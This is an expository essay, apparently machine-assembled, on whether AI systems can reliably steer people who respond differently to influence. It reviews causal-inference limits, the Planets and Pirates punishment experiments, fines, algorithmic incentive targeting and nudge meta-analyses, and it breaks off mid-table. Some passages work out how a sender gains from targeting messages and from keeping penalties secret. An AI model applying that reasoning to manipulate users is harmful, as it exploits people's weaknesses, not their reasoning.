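# Can AI systems reliably steer people who respond differently to the same influence?

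## What reliable steering means when people differ

People respond differently to the same influence. A health warning can persuade one smoker to quit and annoy another. Psychologists, economists and marketers have studied such differences for decades, usually to design better campaigns, treatments or prices. The differences also matter for AI systems, because a chatbot, an advertising platform or a recommender system (the software that picks the next item in a feed) can try to influence millions of people at once and treat each of them differently. Differences between people may limit what such a system can do, or they may help a system that can tell people apart.

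Steering here means using any means short of force to move people's choices, beliefs or desires towards a goal someone else has set. Both a doctor's advice and a fraudster's phone call count. Manipulation is steering that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. An experiment that records only how far people moved cannot distinguish manipulation from other steering. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes a model's propensity to manipulate from the efficacy of its attempts, meaning how much they change beliefs and behaviour. Differences between people mainly affect efficacy.

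### Two opposed arguments

According to one argument, human variety protects a population against mass manipulation. Influence depends on something already present in a person, such as a fear or a gap in what they know. Because people differ in these respects, a message that sways some will leave others unmoved and repel a few, so its effects partly cancel out. Those who are unmoved can also notice the manipulation and warn the rest.

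The argument has no clear proponent in this form. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, come close. They argue that generative AI affected the 2024 elections far less than many commentators had predicted, but they base this on the difficulty of mass persuasion and the limits of personalised messages, and don't claim that variety itself protects people. One finding they cite does fit the argument from variety. Repetition usually makes people believe a statement more, but when people repeatedly encountered false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans came to believe them more and Democrats less.

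The opposite argument is that AI systems can exploit the differences between people. A 2025 essay in Big Think compares present-day advertising to buckshot and predicts that conversational AI agents will turn it into heat-seeking missiles. Such an agent would be an adaptive system. It would get a person talking, infer their temperament and wishes, try an approach, and choose its next move based on how they had responded so far. If everyone were alike, it would only need to find the one best message. The essay is a warning and offers no measurements, but the persuasion researcher Jacob Teeny similarly told Kellogg Insight in *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* that a chatbot could change its tone or arguments in response to a person's remarks, which human persuaders find hard to do on the fly.

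Marketing research reached a similar conclusion well before chatbots. In *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, Kaptein and Eckles (2012) measured how differently consumers responded to common sales techniques and concluded that sellers should adapt the technique to the individual. Choosing which influence each person receives, based on what the sender knows about them, is called targeting.

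The argument that variety protects people assumes that the sender uses one message for everybody or cannot tell which message suits whom, while the argument that variety can be exploited assumes that the sender can tell. *Don't Panic (Yet)* gives several reasons to doubt that the sender can. Good personalisation plausibly needs detailed and current data about each person, and the data that campaigns hold are often noisy or incomplete. The message must then reach the right person and compete for attention. Voters also dislike messages tailored too closely to them, and such a message may turn them against a party they did not already support. These are practical obstacles, though, and a chatbot already in conversation with someone at least does not have to reach them first. AI persuades well in experiments, but large effects are hard to find outside them, so the general evidence does not favour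 either argument.

### Effects that nobody can see directly

A treatment effect is the difference an influence makes to a person or group, compared with what would have happened without it. The average effect is the mean of these differences over everyone who received the influence. Heterogeneity is variation in these differences, not in how people would behave without the influence.

Each definition involves a comparison with something that did not happen. In *Causality*, Imbens and Rubin describe two potential outcomes, what a person does with the message and what the same person does without it. An observer can see at most one of them. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and trace it to Holland (1986), among others. A textbook section, *Problem of causal inference*, uses the example of a patient named Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard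 treatment but only one with a new surgery, so the surgery's effect would be a loss of three years. A doctor who gives her the standard treatment never observes how long she would have lived after surgery.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment at the same moment, as *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* explains. Testing the person twice doesn't solve this, because by the second attempt they remember the first and may have changed for unrelated reasons. Researchers can still estimate an individual effect if they assume that the person responds in much the same way each time.

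Kaptein and Eckles asked 179 students to rate science-fiction novels online, and gave a reason for the selection of each book. Some reasons appealed to consensus (many other people had bought it), others to expert authority or to scarcity, and control messages used none of these. Consensus messages raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect was negative for 41.3% of the students. The true share is probably smaller, because each estimate rested on a handful of ratings, and only 12.8% of the students had an estimate that was negative and statistically significant. In a second experiment, 70 students rated books in three sessions about a week apart, and much of the variation between students persisted. This suggests that differences in response are stable, but without control messages the experiment couldn't show whether any message lowered ratings. The findings also may not extend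 to changing votes, since the students were only rating novels for course credit.

A randomised experiment avoids the problem for groups. People are assigned the message at random, so those who don't receive it stand in for what the others would have done without it. The difference between the groups estimates the average effect, but not the effect on each person. Suppose that 50% of people sign a petition without a message and 55% sign with it. The message may have won over 5% of people and deterred nobody, or it may have won over 50% and deterred 45%, with the remaining 5% signing either way. An advertiser might not care which is true, but someone who wants to know whether the message backfired on some people cannot find out from these totals.

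Differences in behaviour also don't prove that the effects differ. Suppose one person has a 20% chance of signing and another has a 70% chance, and a message raises each by 5 percentage points, to 25% and 75%. The two still behave very differently, but the message had the same effect on both. Or suppose a message raises everyone's chance from 50% to 55%. Then 45% of recipients still do not sign, and an onlooker may call them resistant, although the message raised their chances as much as everyone else's.

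Differences in how people behave are easily mistaken for differences in how an intervention affects them. Behavioral Scientist's *One Size Doesn't Have to Fit All* argues that interventions affect people differently, and notes that variation in behaviour between people is sometimes larger than an intervention's average effect. That is true, but it would be equally true if the intervention had the same effect on everyone.

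The article's own trial is better evidence. The researchers told a treatment group to act in a bold, talkative and assertive way for a week and tracked their well-being by smartphone. Well-being rose overall. Extraverts had several benefits and no drawbacks, whereas the more introverted participants gained least and reported tiredness, negative emotion and feeling inauthentic. Extraversion is a moderator here, meaning a measured trait that the size of the effect varies with. Researchers can detect this kind of heterogeneity by estimating the average effect separately at each level of the trait. The article also describes messages about how people ought to behave, which worked on people low in impulsivity and backfired on people high in it. The effect of messages about how others actually behave did not differ in this way. So a trait can change how people respond to one message but not another,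 and a sender who cannot tell people apart may be able to avoid the problem by changing the message.

What people want raises the same difficulty as what they do. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, not just in a single choice, and it outlasts the influence. Tastes also change on their own, so a shift can be attributed to the system only if it would not have happened anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used this comparison to measure preference shifts in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They took the items that simulated users chose under a recommender and scored them twice, once by the preferences the users had developed under that recommender and once by the preferences they would have developed under a baseline, such as a recommender that picked items at random. A large gap between the scores means that users enjoy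 what they get mainly because the system has changed their tastes.

Their simulation also bears on the two opposed arguments. Preferences stayed fairly spread out under the random recommender. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over the long run pushed them towards a single spot, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, and a recommender that looked only at the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The users were artificial and followed a model of preference change from earlier research, so the result shows only that this could happen. Still, both arguments rest on the assumption that a population's variety is fixed, and a system with enough time might reduce it.

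### Four goals

Whether steering is reliable depends on what the sender wants to achieve. Suppose a message changes each person's chance of choosing some option, and these changes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Zero is then one standard deviation below the mean, so about 84% of people move in the intended direction and the message backfires for the other 16%.

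This much heterogeneity hardly matters if the goal is to move an average. Over a million independent people, the uncertainty in the average is 5 pp divided by the square root of a million, or 0.005 pp. The average is almost certain to fall between 4.98 and 5.02 pp, even though the message backfires on about 159,000 people. However, the assumed distribution may be wrong. If the sender tested the message on students and then sent it to pensioners, or if a scandal breaks in the meantime, the real mean may not be 5 pp, and a larger audience would not correct that error.

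When the sender needs to win a majority, the result also depends on how much support there is beforehand. Among a million people, an average effect of 5 percentage points turns 48% support into 53%, a safe win. If support starts at 44%, the same effect raises it to only 49%, and the sender loses even though 84% of the people moved the intended way. The distance to the majority threshold therefore matters more than how much the effects vary between people, unless the sender can find the people who are both close to changing sides and easy to move.

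A message can be highly dependable across a city but much less certain to move one chosen person, such as the mayor. If the sender knows nothing about the person, the message has an 84% chance of moving them in the intended direction at all, and a 50% chance of moving them by at least 5 percentage points. Someone who does move may still refuse. If their chance of agreeing rises from 48% to 53%, they will refuse 47 times in 100.

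Moving everyone in a group is harder still. With an 84% chance for each person, the chance that five independent people all move the intended way is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. For twenty people it is about 3%. Variety does protect a group, then, when any one member can block a decision or expose a plot. The protection weakens when the members resemble one another. Five colleagues who share a background and read the same news may respond almost identically, which raises the chance of moving all five from 42% towards 84%. The protection disappears if the sender needs to move only one of the five, because the chance that at least one of them moves the intended way is above 99.9%.

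If the standard deviation of people's responses doubles to 10 pp, the average effect is still 5 pp, but the chance of moving one chosen person the intended way falls from 84% to 69%, and the chance of moving all five falls from 42% to 16%. So variation between people does little by itself to protect a population's average opinion, but it gives fairly good protection to a group that must decide unanimously.

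### What targeting can add

All of these figures assume that everybody receives the same message. A sender with several messages can do better by matching them to people, and the most that the matching can add to the average has an exact expression. Write effect(i,k) for the effect of message k on person i, and E for the average over people. Then:

gain from perfect targeting = E[max over k of effect(i,k)] − max over k of E[effect(i,k)]

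The first term is the average result when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second term is the highest average result possible from sending everyone the same message. The gain cannot be negative, because a sender who knows every effect could always choose the same message for everyone.

Take a population of two equal groups and two messages, with effects in percentage points:

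| | Group one | Group two | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message A | +6 | −2 | 2 |
| Message B | 0 | +5 | 2.5 |
| Best message for each group | +6 | +5 | 5.5 |

Without targeting, the sender should send B to everyone, for an average effect of 2.5 pp. With perfect targeting, the sender sends A to group one and B to group two, which raises the average effect by 3 pp to 5.5 pp, more than double.

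That gain arises because group one responds better to A and group two responds better to B. If one message instead moved the groups by 12 and 6 percentage points and the other moved them by 6 and 3, group one would respond twice as strongly as group two to either message. But the first message would be best for both groups, so targeting would add nothing.

Knowing whom to leave alone may add little too. In the bell curve example with a mean of 5 pp, suppose the sender can only send the message or stay silent, and knows exactly whom the message would backfire on. The sender could skip those people, giving each of them an effect of zero. This would raise the average from 5 pp to only about 5.4 pp, because most of the people who move the wrong way do not move far.

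No real system has exact estimates of the effects. In the example with two groups, suppose a system identifies a person's group correctly with probability p, whichever group the person is in. Members of group one then move by 6p on average, since a mistake sends them message B, which has no effect on them. Members of group two move by 5p − 2(1 − p), since a mistake sends them message A, which moves them the wrong way. Averaged over both groups, the effect is 6.5p − 1. At 70% accuracy this is 3.55 pp, so the system keeps about a third of the possible gain over sending B to everyone. Targeting beats B for everyone only when 6.5p − 1 exceeds 2.5, which requires accuracy above about 54%. The break-even point is above 50% because sending B to everyone works better than guessing. If accuracy is known to be lower, a sensible system will send B to everyone.

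The 54% figure depends on these invented numbers. The system would need to be more accurate if the two messages differed less in whom they suited, or if mistakes caused larger backfires. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that studies of personalised AI persuasion conflict, with one reporting a significant advantage for messages tailored to psychological profiles and another reporting only small effects from personalisation. Differences in these conditions may help explain the conflict. A weak result can mean that the system often chose the wrong message, or that one message was best for nearly everybody.

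Questionnaires have so far helped only modestly to predict how people will respond to influence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports three experiments in which participants completed a standard scale of susceptibility to persuasion. Within each experiment, the scale predicted outcomes only weakly and inconsistently. Its most useful component was need for cognition, a disposition towards effortful thinking. Each additional standard deviation on this component was associated with 3.9 percentage points less persuasion. Expertise in the subject did not predict greater resistance.

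Even an accurate scale of this sort would be of limited use for targeting, because a general susceptibility score can suggest whom to approach but not which message to use. Kaptein and Eckles found that a single dimension of persuadability could not account for the differences among their students. Some students rated books higher after an appeal to consensus and lower after an appeal to authority, the kind of reversal that makes targeting worthwhile. Age, gender and personality scores explained part of the pattern. The students' own earlier responses, which an adaptive system collects routinely, explained more of it. However, the two experiments did not test whether messages chosen from such a record would have persuaded the students any better.

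## Punishment: why some people do not change course

A sender can also steer people by attaching a penalty to a choice, as a city does with parking fines. Some people respond quickly and others keep paying. A common explanation is that the second group cares less about the penalty or more about the reward. Psychologists in Sydney have collected evidence for another explanation, which is that many people who keep incurring a penalty dislike it as much as anyone but have not worked out which of their actions causes it.

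### The Planets and Pirates game

The evidence comes from an online game called Planets and Pirates, in which the player trades with two planets by clicking on them. Each click starts a two-second countdown, after which the player has a 50% chance of earning 100 points. For two three-minute blocks nothing else happens, and the best strategy is to keep trading with both planets.

The researchers then warn the player about pirates and run three more blocks. Both planets give points as before, but in the standard version each click on one of them now has a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship. Six seconds after it appears, the ship takes 20% of all the player's points. Clicks on the other planet attract a harmless ship just as often. On about half of the visits, the player can spend 50 points on a shield. The researchers don't say which planet attracts the pirates, and a player who works it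 out will do best by trading only with the safe one.

After every block, players rate how much they like each planet, ship and outcome, and estimate how often one leads to another. These answers help to distinguish between different explanations for the same behaviour. Someone who keeps clicking on the punished planet may not mind losing points, may find the rewards too tempting, may be making little effort, or may not know that this planet causes the losses.

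In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) recruited 245 psychology students, of whom 135 passed the attention checks. By the last block, 43 of those 135 strongly preferred the safe planet. The other 92 showed no reliable preference and, on average, did not gain a significant number of points while the pirates were present.

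The two groups disliked the attacks equally. The students who failed to avoid them liked the rewards slightly less than the others did, the opposite of what we would expect if they were more strongly drawn to reward. Both groups clicked at similar overall rates, and both knew which ship was dangerous. They differed in whether they knew which planet attracted it. A statistical model could place 84.7% of the students in the correct group based on their beliefs about which planet led to attacks. Questionnaires on impulsivity, anxiety and personality did not distinguish the groups.

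The game adapts a task for rodents, and the rodents had varied in much the same way. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* also describes a small group of hypersensitive animals, which at first reduced both safe and punished behaviour.

The 2021 experiment measured beliefs and behaviour together, so it could not show that ignorance caused the behaviour. The obvious test was to tell people the rule and see whether their behaviour changed.

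### Three responses to the same penalty

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, ran that test in three experiments with 404 students. After the three punished blocks, they showed each player which planet attracted the pirates. Players had to answer questions about the rule correctly before starting a final block. A clustering algorithm then sorted the players by how they divided their clicks just before and just after the disclosure.

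| Experiment | What varied between players | Sensitive | Unaware | Compulsive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Delay before the ship appeared | 34 | 92 | 41 |
| 2 | Chance that a click attracted a ship | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| 3 | Rare, severe losses or frequent, mild ones | 33 | 39 | 22 |
| All | | 104 (26%) | 191 (47%) | 109 (27%) |

Sensitive players learned from experience to avoid the punished planet. Unaware players did not, but once they were told the rule, they avoided the planet about as well as Sensitive players. Compulsive players changed their behavior only a little after being told, and continued to lose points they could have kept. The label "compulsive" describes this persistence and does not imply a particular cause or a diagnosis.

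The Unaware players are the best evidence against explanations based on motive. The disclosure did not change what a point was worth or how much an attack took, so if these players had carried on because they did not mind the losses, learning the rule should have made little difference. All three groups also gave similar ratings for how much they valued rewards and attacks. Lack of effort doesn't explain the pattern either. Before the pirates arrived, all three groups clicked about 47 times a minute, and the Unaware and Compulsive players later kept trading with both planets, which takes more work than trading with one.

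The reason the Compulsive players persisted is less clear. As a group, they went on blaming the safe planet for attacks, although they had just passed a test on the rule. Many individual players did correct their beliefs and came to like the punished planet less, yet still clicked on it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suggest that some may have discounted information that contradicted their own experience. Some may also have been content with their results. Among players with the standard 20% chance of a ship, Compulsive players gained an average of 272 points in the last block before the disclosure, whereas Unaware players lost an average of 315. The experiments did not test either explanation.

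Delaying the pirate ship by up to three seconds had no detectable effect on how many players fell into each group, but changing the chance of attracting one did. More players became Sensitive when each click on the punished planet had a 40% chance of attracting a ship, and more became Compulsive when the chance was 10%.

More frequent attacks also take more points overall, so the third experiment held the expected loss constant at 4% of a player's points per click. One group faced a 10% chance of losing 40% of their points, and the other faced a 40% chance of losing 10%. The players with frequent, mild losses avoided the punished planet more, so the greater severity of the rare losses did not make up for their rarity. No experiment raised the severity while keeping the frequency fixed, so a harsher penalty may still have its own effect, particularly on people who already know what causes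 it.

### How stable the types are

Students taking part for course credit are an unusual population. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the game with 267 people aged 18 to 63, recruited online from 24 countries. Each person played one of the two versions with equal expected losses, assigned at random. The same three types appeared in almost the same proportions as before: 70 Sensitive (26%), 126 Unaware (47%) and 71 Compulsive (27%). Frequent, mild punishment again worked better than rare, severe punishment.

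This experiment also tested whether persistence was a habit that players no longer noticed. After each block, players estimated how they had divided their clicks and said what division would have earned the most. All three types described their own behaviour accurately and thought it was close to the best strategy, so the Compulsive players were persisting deliberately.

Six months later, 128 of the participants played again, with the colours and positions of the planets reshuffled. Most fell into the same type as before, but the first result predicted the second only moderately (0.26 on a measure where 1 is perfect prediction). Zeng and colleagues gave each person the same version of the game both times. Because the version affects which type people fall into, some of the apparent stability may come from the game and not from the person.

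Few traits were associated with people's types. Older people were more likely to be Compulsive players. People who did worse at the retest reported less cognitive flexibility (the ability to see alternatives and adapt in difficult situations) than those who stayed the same. Habitual tendencies and alcohol use were unrelated to whether people changed type. Once the researchers knew a person's first result, none of the questionnaires helped them predict the second.

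Past behaviour was therefore a better guide than self-description, as it was for the students who rated novels for Kaptein and Eckles. But a system would need to have observed behaviour that distinguishes one type of person from another. In the 2023 experiments, Unaware and Compulsive players divided their clicks in much the same way until they learned the rule. Before then, only the number of points they had recently gained helped to tell them apart, and it accounted for about 5% of the difference. A system would mostly have to disclose the rule and see how players responded.

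### What telling people the rule achieves

Among the 404 students, 26% avoided the punished planet before the disclosure and 73% did afterwards. That is enough for a sender who wants most people to comply, but much less useful to one who needs everyone to, since five independent people would all comply only about 21% of the time.

Targeting would add little here, because telling people the rule helped the Unaware players a great deal and did no harm to the others. That could change if researchers found something that worked on the Compulsive players, such as a different reward schedule, but in these experiments they received only punishment and information.

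The results are less encouraging for a sender who wants to keep the rule secret. In the game, an undisclosed penalty changed the behaviour of only about a quarter of the students. Suppose a platform shows a user's posts to fewer people whenever the user criticises the company. Users who respond like the Unaware players might notice and resent their shrinking audience but keep criticising the company because they don't connect the two. A secret penalty would probably work better if it were frequent and consistent, but it would also be easier to expose.

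### From lost points to a real fine

Lost points, like real sanctions, are uncertain. Most speeding and most social deception goes undetected, so people outside the laboratory also have to learn from rare penalties. The stakes, however, are very different. The students played for course credit and an unspecified chance of a prize, and the online participants earned £9 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. Somebody who ignores a small bonus may still respond to the threat of losing a driving licence. The results therefore don't show that punishment cannot influence 27% of people, especially as the share changed with the frequency of the attacks.

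The 2023 experiments also excluded 371 of 775 students, mostly to avoid mistaking carelessness for a response to punishment. That is sensible for studying learning, but a government or a platform cannot exclude inattentive people, who may be less likely to notice what a penalty is for. Zeng and colleagues say it is not yet known how the game relates to more complex decisions in real life.

A fine, unlike the pirates, also conveys something about what other people think, and this can change its effect even when everyone knows the rule. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents arrived more than ten minutes late.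 They removed it twelve weeks later.

Late arrivals in these six centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force, and averaged about 19 in the four weeks after its removal. In the four centres without a fine, the average went from 10 to about 9 and then 8 over the same periods. Late arrivals rose in every centre with a fine, by about 70% to 130%, so the overall rise did not come from one group of unusual parents. But the records do not track individual parents, so some may still have become more punctual.

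Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and do not claim to know which is right. The contract had not said what would happen to parents who were late, so parents may have feared something serious, such as the centre excluding their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they would face. Alternatively, parents may have regarded the teacher's waiting as a favour that they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The first explanation accounts more easily for why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because parents had already learned that the centre was lenient. The second accounts for it only if people continue to treat something as a purchase when its price falls to zero.

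If the first explanation is right, the day-care parents and the Unaware players both adjusted to what they learned about the consequences of their behaviour. The players learned that a choice had worse consequences than they had thought, while the parents learned that the consequences of lateness were milder than they had feared. A sender with a weak sanction may therefore do better to leave it vague. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

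Later evidence casts some doubt on how general the effect is. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019) turned the day-care study into a survey experiment, in which people recruited online read about the situation and said how they expected to behave. They anticipated less lateness when a fine was introduced. The 2020 version adds that respondents returned to their original behaviour when the fine ended, and that there was very little sign of fines displacing social motives. But people may not foresee how a fine would change their sense of obligation, and the researchers caution that a survey is not a field experiment. The Haifa result is still evidence that a small fine can backfire, though it comes from ten centres in one city.

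### Punishing people who cooperate

People who receive a sanction can also retaliate. Economists study this with the public goods game, in which group members choose how much to contribute to a shared project. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran it with 1,120 students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. In each round, each member of a group of four received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Every token contributed gave each of the four members 0.4 tokens. A contributor lost 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, but if everybody contributed everything, each member ended the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

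Groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, members saw what the others had contributed and could pay one token to take three from another member, spending up to ten tokens on each person. They did not learn who had punished them.

With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston (29% to 90% of the tokens people had). Without it, the range was much narrower, from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen. Melbourne's students contributed an average of 14.1 tokens when punishment was available. In Athens and Riyadh, average contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without it. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, with at least weak statistical significance, and made no significant difference in the other five.

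The cities differed most in how often people punished others who had contributed as much as they had or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in some cities, but in others people punished generous members as harshly as free riders. The more of it there was in a city, the less its groups contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Revenge is one likely motive, because across the whole sample, people who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. They could not identify who had punished them, so they may have targeted high contributors as the most likely suspects. Low contributors also have less reason to give more if generosity attracts punishment.

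Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where residents were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These country-level moderators might help a sender predict where mutual sanctions would fail, but they are correlations across 16 groups of students and do not show what caused the differences. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but notes that China had relatively little of it despite scoring poorly on democratic measures.

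The rules of the game can also produce large differences. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) reports experiments on many versions of the game, all with the same recruitment, procedures and interface. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but punishing is costly for both sides, and its effect on overall welfare varied widely. In the validation experiments, punishment lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 under some rules and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 under others. Knowing a population well is therefore not enough to predict whether letting its members punish one another will leave them better off. A platform that writes the rules can try several versions and keep the one that works.

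## Incentives and nudges assigned by algorithm

A platform that tries several versions of its rules can also learn which version suits which person. Opitz, Sliwka and colleagues tested this approach on pay in *The Algorithmic Assignment of Incentive Schemes* (2023; final version in *Management Science*, 2025). They ran two experiments with about 12,000 workers on MTurk, an Amazon website where people do short online tasks for money.

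### Six ways to pay for the same work

In the first experiment, 6,065 workers answered a survey about their age, gender, education, personality and preferences. They then had ten minutes to press the A and B keys in turn, scoring a point for each pair. The researchers randomly gave each worker either a fixed wage or one of six schemes.

| Scheme | What the worker could earn |
| --- | --- |
| Piece rate | 5 cents per 100 points |
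| Bonus framed as a gain | $1 for reaching 2,000 points |
| Bonus framed as a loss | $1, which the worker lost by scoring under 2,000 points |
| Gift | $1 whatever the score, with a request to aim for 2,000 points |
| Rank | 2 cents for each percent of earlier participants the worker beat, with live feedback |
| Charity | 3 cents per 100 points, plus 2 cents for Doctors Without Borders |

All six schemes raised output above what workers produced under the fixed wage. The bonus framed as a loss produced the highest average output, so an employer who had to choose one scheme for everybody would sensibly choose it. A targeting algorithm is worth using only if it raises output more than giving everyone that bonus would.

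### How the algorithm estimates a response

Each worker received only one form of pay, so the algorithm has to predict what they would have scored under another. It uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 40.

For the rank scheme, the algorithm trains one forest to predict scores from the survey answers of workers who had that scheme, and a second forest to do the same for workers on the fixed wage. Suppose a worker scored 2,100 points under the rank scheme, and the second forest predicts that they would have scored 1,700 on the fixed wage. The first estimate of the scheme's effect on this worker is the difference, 400 points. For workers who had the fixed wage, the algorithm subtracts their actual score from the score that the first forest predicts for them under the rank scheme.

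These estimates are very noisy, because the difference includes anything else that affected a worker's score that day. A third forest therefore learns across workers to predict the effect from survey answers alone. Once the researchers have repeated this for each scheme, the algorithm can use a new worker's answers to choose the scheme with the largest predicted effect.

Opitz and colleagues compared this method with three others on data from the first experiment and kept the one that performed best. After the same kind of comparison, they kept only three schemes: the loss bonus, the rank scheme and the charity scheme.

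Age and altruism were usually among the most useful predictors. The algorithm tended to give older workers the loss bonus and altruistic workers the charity scheme, and it steered altruists away from the rank scheme. Women were more likely than men to get the loss bonus. Some of the other patterns went against common sense. Workers who described themselves as competitive were less likely to get the rank scheme, and a survey measure of loss aversion predicted so little that the researchers dropped it. But conscientious workers tended to get the loss bonus, which fits a finding in Behavioral Scientist that conscientious people are more sensitive to losses.

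### The gain over the single best scheme

Of the 6,378 workers in the second experiment, 230 were a control group that received the fixed wage, 3,088 received the loss bonus, and 3,060 received whichever scheme the algorithm chose for them. The loss bonus raised output by 23.9% over the fixed wage, and the algorithm's choices raised it by 29.3%. Compared with giving everyone the loss bonus, targeting therefore increased the effect of incentives by 22.5% and output by just over 4%.

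The algorithm gave 39% of its workers the loss bonus, which was also the benchmark, so it could not improve on the benchmark for them. Nearly all the gain came from the 48% who got the rank scheme, who produced about 7% more than similar workers on the loss bonus. For the 13% who got the charity scheme, the estimated gain was about 2% and could easily have been due to chance.

That 7% was much smaller than the first experiment had suggested. In that experiment, the workers to whom the algorithm would have assigned the rank scheme scored about 21% higher under it than under the loss bonus. But the forests were trained on data from those same workers, and a model nearly always performs better on its training data than on new data. A sender who relied on results from the training data would expect far too much from targeting.

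The second experiment also had no group in which everybody received the rank scheme. If that scheme worked better for nearly all of the new sample, some of the gain would have come from the scheme itself rather than from matching. This is less likely because the rank scheme's average in the first experiment was slightly below that of the loss bonus.

A more serious limitation is that the gain came mostly from workers who had also taken part in the first experiment. Among these workers, about a third of the total, the algorithm beat the loss bonus by about 10%. Among the 4,282 new workers, the gain was only about 1.6% and not statistically significant. The algorithm did not look up the returning workers' earlier results, but it had been trained on data that included those results.

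Opitz and colleagues looked for reasons. New workers were younger and less educated on average, but the algorithm did no better on those who most resembled the original sample. It did better on new workers who answered the survey consistently. Some pairs of questions asked about the same trait in opposite ways, such as whether the worker does a thorough job and whether they tend to be lazy, so careless answers were easy to spot. The gain was close to 9% among the most consistent quarter of new workers, and about as large among the quarter predicted by a separate model to be most likely to come back for more work. An earlier version of the paper, *The Targeted Assignment of Incentive Schemes* (2022), reports that the gain roughly doubled for workers whose consistency was one standard deviation above average and vanished for those one standard deviation below.

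These explanations came after the main result and are less certain. They suggest that the algorithm failed on many new workers because it had poor information about them, not because their responses were inherently unpredictable. An employer or platform with a long record of someone's behaviour would have better information than a hurried survey provides. But workers who know how the system works could answer strategically to get the scheme they prefer. The experiment involved a bonus of about a dollar for ten minutes of pressing keys. The researchers leave open whether an algorithm trained on one task would work on another.

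### Nudges and a disputed average

Unlike a pay scheme, which changes what a choice is worth, a nudge changes only how the choice appears, for instance by making one option the default or by sending a reminder. People remain free to choose as before. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 studies and concluded that nudging is effective and widely applicable. Their 447 effect sizes averaged d = 0.43, or 43% of a standard deviation, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of this size puts the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who received no nudge.

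Mertens and colleagues also found moderate publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes but not failures. Such bias can produce a large average effect even when the true effect is zero. If many studies tested a useless nudge, each with 50 people in the nudged group and 50 in the control group, about one study in 40 would by chance find a positive effect that passes the usual test of statistical significance. If only those studies were published, their average effect would be about d = 0.47.

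Journals publish some failures, so the size of the correction depends on assumptions about which results are missing. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by averaging over several statistical models to allow for uncertainty about those assumptions. After the correction, they found no evidence that nudges work. This doesn't show that the average effect is exactly zero, but it removes most of the support for the original conclusion. Results outside academic journals also point to smaller effects. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* cites a comparison in which nudges had an average impact of 8.7% in published studies, against 1.4% when run by nudge units, the organisations that apply nudges in practice.

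Neither average measures how much the effects of nudges vary. An average of 0.43 could come from nudges that all work moderately well, or from a few that work very well and many that do nothing. Some nudges could still work even if the corrected average were zero. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the average itself isn't meaningful because the results it combines are too different. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) reach the conclusion in their title, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, though they make a few exceptions, such as defaults.

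Estimates for particular kinds of nudge are often too uncertain to be useful. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* found an average effect of d = 0.58 for defaults across 14 results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. The estimate for changing an option's appearance was larger, at 0.81, but it came from two results and its interval ran from −5.84 to 7.47.

Such variation between studies is also a poor guide to variation between people, because studies usually differ in the nudge, the setting and the participants at once. To learn whether individuals respond differently, researchers need to give the same nudge to many people in one place.

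### Whom to remind

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed a trial with over 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the priority deadline. In the trial, randomly chosen students received extra texts and emails telling them, for example, that they had not yet renewed or where to get free help. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018. So a specific nudge can work well even if nudges in general do not. The researchers found no sign that the reminders discouraged any group of students.

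They then asked which students a college should remind if it could remind only half of them. Many organisations would choose the students least likely to file, since they seem to need the most help. The researchers could estimate the results of this and other rules from the 2017 trial. Among the students each rule selected, they compared those who had received reminders with those who had not.

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
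| --- | --- |
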